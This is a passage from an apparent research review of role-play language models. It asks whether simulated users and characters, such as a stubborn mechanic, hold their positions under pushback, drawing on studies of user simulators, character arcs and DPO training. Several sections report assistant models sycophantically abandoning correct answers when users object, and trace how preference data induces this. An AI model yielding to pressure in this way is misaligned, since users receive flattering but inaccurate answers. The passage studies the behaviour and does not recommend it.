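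A second comparison suggests what Luna was reacting to. A judge had rated whether the assistant's position was correct.

| Assistant's stance | Assistant's position | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

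Real users mostly responded to disagreement, whereas Luna mostly responded to errors. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer would never see anything fall in. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, speaking as that user, explained why it was wrong.

Such a model would struggle to play the mechanic. The advice to have her shoulder looked at is sensible, so a model that objects mainly to errors would have little reason to object to it. The mechanic refuses because of who is giving the advice and what she thinks of advice in general. Even if a developer removed all flattery from the model, its mechanic would still agree, because the user is right.

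Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On a separate sample, this restored a realistic difference between challenges and endorsements, mainly because Luna corrected its own side less. Showing Luna real users' messages from similar situations had no effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came close to the real difference without special instructions, though they pushed back far more often than people do.

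Luna's result also depends on what counts as pushback. After 21.2% of challenges, it produced messages saying that the assistant had misread the request, and about half of these messages were disguised insistence. Counting those as pushback shrinks the gap to between −0.08 and −0.05. Language models assigned all the labels, and the conversations contain unusually explicit challenges. Real users pushed back on only 8–10% of a random sample of challenges.

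### A customer simulator before and after GRPO

Unlike those two studies, *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained the simulator, using transcripts of Chinese telemarketing calls for financial products. It trained Qwen3.5-9B by SFT on real customers' replies and then by GRPO in full conversations with a fixed sales agent. The profiles include agreeableness, so a profile can call for a difficult customer.

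Half of the GRPO reward measures how closely the customer's replies match the profile. A separate model infers a profile from everything the customer said and compares it with the target profile. The other half scores each reply for coherence, spoken style, variety and fit with the current topic.

| Measure | Best or hardest general model, prompted | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with profile (0–1) | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.926 |
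| Quality of the sales agent's answers on rare topics | 4.18 | 3.56 | 3.49 |
| Perplexity on real customers' replies | – | 17.52 | 17.49 |

A lower score for the agent means the customers were harder to handle. SFT accounted for most of that difference, and GRPO added little. GRPO did improve the match with the profile, but that match was also its training reward, so the gain is weaker evidence than it looks.

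Perplexity, which was not part of the reward, rises when the model assigns lower probability to what real customers said. People who receive marketing calls presumably refuse often, so if GRPO had made the simulated customers much more accommodating, real refusals should have become less probable and perplexity should have risen. It stayed level. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, judge training made real replies much less probable, but their model had not gone through SFT on human dialogue first. Because perplexity averages over all words, it could still miss a change in a few important refusals, and Li, Chang and colleagues did not count how often the simulated customers gave in.

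### Partial concessions

Counting how many characters hold their position is difficult because a character can soften its position without abandoning it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preset Identities*, had GPT-4o play 30 residents discussing a proposed waste incinerator. Each resident had an assigned position on a scale from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection). A newcomer then made emotional appeals about jobs.

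In interviews after one such simulation, 20 of the 30 residents had changed their rating. Eight of them were environmental advocates who moved from 7 to 6. These eight acknowledged the need for jobs but stayed on the environmental side, and they rated their trust in the newcomer at only 3 out of 7. Simply counting changed answers would not distinguish them from advocates who had switched sides.

"Aches a bit, I'll give you that. Still not going" would move the mechanic from 7 to 6, and may even be a better reply than a flat denial because it shows that she heard the user. "I'll ring the doctor tomorrow" would move her to the other side of the scale.

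Zhang and colleagues also found that, in runs without any conversation or persuasion, residents who started out neutral moved an average of 0.69 points towards the environmental side. Some of what looks like yielding to persuasion may therefore be the model returning to its default opinions.

### Changes that the story justifies

Characters also change their minds for good reasons, so a model that never let them would also be unfaithful. *ArcANE* tests this with 87 main characters from 19 novels. For each character, language models trace how a value, motive or relationship changes over the book and divide the change into phases. Human annotators checked the 223 changes proposed for the test novels and accepted 205.

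The model then answers the same question in character at each phase. The former bully who asks Harry Potter for help is one of 4,854 such scenarios. A judge scores each answer against a reference for its phase, then scores whether the answers together change in the right direction and at the right points. A Harry who forgives everyone from the first book onwards, or who never forgives anyone, would score badly on this second measure.

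Models played the phases better when the prompt described the character's development so far. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.4 out of 100 with it and 57.7 with the next best kind of background. A much shorter note, giving only the kind of change and the current phase, worked nearly as well for two of the three models that received it. The third, which the researchers had trained with SFT and DPO, needed the full description. Another character's development in the same format didn't help it.

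All three judges gave GRPO the highest scores for individual phases, but they disagreed about the sequence as a whole. One scored the GRPO model 5.7 points higher than the DPO model, and the other two scored it 5.0 and 5.8 points lower. The reward had covered one phase at a time. A mechanic character trained this way might be suitably stubborn in one scene and suitably softened in a later one, with no believable change between them.

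In *ArcANE*, characters always change because of events in the plot. The paper leaves open what should happen when a user challenges a character in conversation. A test for the mechanic could combine plot events with user challenges. In one version, the user just repeats the advice three times. In the other, her arm gives out while she is lifting a toolbox, and then the user repeats the advice once. She should refuse in the first version and might reasonably agree in the second. Abdulhai and colleagues' reward, which compares each line with a fixed profile, would penalise her for agreeing in either.

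### Agreement before and after preference training

The cleanest test of whether training makes characters yield would apply the same pressure to one model after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. *ArcANE* has role-play models from each of these stages but scores how well they fit the story, not whether they yield, and the evaluations of CRPO and RAPO don't measure yielding either. Researchers have run this test on assistants.

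*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, some mild and some forceful. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the final reinforcement learning stage.

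Nothing in the DPO data obviously taught the model to give in to objections. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. The cause seems to be which models wrote the replies. In half of the main data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

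DPO rewards whatever makes a reply more typical of the preferred writer than of the rejected one. If *p_C* and *p_R* are the probabilities that the two writers give a reply, and *s_C* and *s_R* are how often they yield, then

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}, \qquad \text{with } \ln\frac{s_C}{s_R} \text{ as a rough measure of the pull towards yielding}$$

For the two Qwen models, the second quantity is ln 22.5, or about +3.1, and swapping the labels makes it −3.1. The model gave in 35% of the time when trained on these pairs with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with the labels swapped. Across 15 pairs of writers, the second quantity explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

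This is a risk for role-play developers who have a large assistant write the preferred lines and a small model the rejected ones, as in Maiya and colleagues' character training. Even if every preferred line is properly curt, the mechanic might still pick up the assistant's tendency to back down. The risk should be lower when one model writes both replies, as in Ji and colleagues' method. However, Blank and colleagues tested only factual questions, and a strong persona in the preferred replies might counteract the effect.

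DPO doesn't always make a model yield more often. In the official version of Tülu 3, which used replies from a larger mix of models, the rate of yielding fell slightly at the DPO stage. The rate more than doubled when the researchers replaced those replies with ones from the two Qwen models.

DPO's effect on OLMo 3 also looks smaller under heavier pressure. In Yang and colleagues' factual test, users escalated from simple disagreement to claims of authority, then arguments, then citations. The model already gave up most of its correct answers after SFT, and DPO raised that rate by only about 3 points. Pressure that strong may overwhelm the SFT model, leaving less room for DPO to raise the rate further. A kind remark about a shoulder is closer to the mild pressure under which DPO's effect was easier to see.

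### Firmness and pressure

A model can also yield less often just because it was surer of its answer to begin with. Yao and colleagues separate the two with a gap and a push. Applied to the mechanic, the gap is how far the curt reply leads the softened one before the user presses her, and the push is how much of that lead the user removes:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log\frac{p(\text{curt})}{p(\text{softened})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_{\text{pressed}}$$

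Suppose one version of the character starts with a probability of 0.9 for the curt reply and 0.1 for the softened one, a log-odds gap of 2.2. If pressure from the user reduces that gap by 1.8, the curt reply is still more likely, at about 0.6. Another version starts at 0.7 and 0.3, a gap of 0.85, and the same pressure makes its softened reply more likely, at about 0.72.

SFT on plenty of curt dialogue may make the mechanic almost certain to refuse at first, but that bigger initial lead may not protect the character when the user asks again. The evidence for this comes from assistants. Yao and colleagues asked 13 versions of five models multiple-choice questions and then objected to their answers. When the objection named another answer, most of the models with post-training gave up answers they had strongly favoured nearly as often as ones they had only slightly favoured.

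Repeated pressure therefore needs its own test. Huang and Cai's design would suit role-play because every version of the model starts from the same prewritten answer. It also includes a neutral remark for comparison, which is needed because models change their answers even without pressure. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B changed the prewritten answer 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

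For the mechanic, the first answer would be her line about the bilge pump. The user would then either urge her again to see a doctor or mention the weather before the subject came up again. If she gave way 40% of the time after the urging and 15% after the remark about the weather, the pressure would account for 25 of the 40 percentage points. *ArcANE* released its SFT, DPO and GRPO models, all trained from Qwen3-32B, so anyone could run this comparison across the three methods. The test should also include a meek clerk, because a method that stopped him from giving way would have made him less faithful.
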